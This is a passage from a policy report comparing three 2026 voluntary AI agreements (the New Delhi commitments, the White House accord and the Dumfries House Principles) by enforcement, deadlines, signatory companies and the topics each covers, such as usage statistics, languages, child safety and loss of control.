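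The document has no deadlines, and no organisation checks whether companies follow it. The Ditchley Foundation says the aim is to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. Thesis9 expects the main benefit to be indirect, because campaigners and journalists can quote the principles back at companies that welcomed them.

None of the published summaries of the Dumfries House Principles mentions usage statistics or testing in different languages. The principles cover work, including the entry-level jobs where young people start, but include no promise to publish data showing what is happening to those jobs. Their closest equivalent to the multilingual pledge is a general respect for other cultures. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, writes that they recognise the value of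 knowledge "across communities and cultures". A company could agree with that without testing its chatbot in languages such as Welsh or Kannada.

### The three agreements side by side

The entries for the two later agreements rely on press accounts and official announcements.

| | New Delhi commitments | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
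| Companies | eleven, four of them Indian | six, all American | at least six took part, no list of signatories |
| Checks | none named | auditors and board committees | none |
| Deadlines | next summit, for usage statistics only | December 2026 and January 2027 | none |
| Usage statistics | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Languages | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Child safety | no | not mentioned | yes, in general terms |
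| Loss of control | no | yes | yes, in general terms |
| Concentration of power | no | not mentioned | yes, in general terms |

The later agreements do less about participation than about safety. Company heads and the American government agreed on the White House accord between themselves. Civil society contributed to the Dumfries House Principles, which is an improvement, but the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether those contributions changed anything.

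Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the New Delhi commitments, the Dumfries House talks and the White House accord. Meta signed the New Delhi commitments and the White House accord. Microsoft and Amazon joined the New Delhi commitments and the Dumfries House talks but are not among the six companies in the White House accord. Reports of the two later agreements do not mention Cohere, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai or Soket. The New Delhi commitments are the only one of these international pledges that the four Indian companies are known to have joined, and they do not require the companies to do anything about safety.
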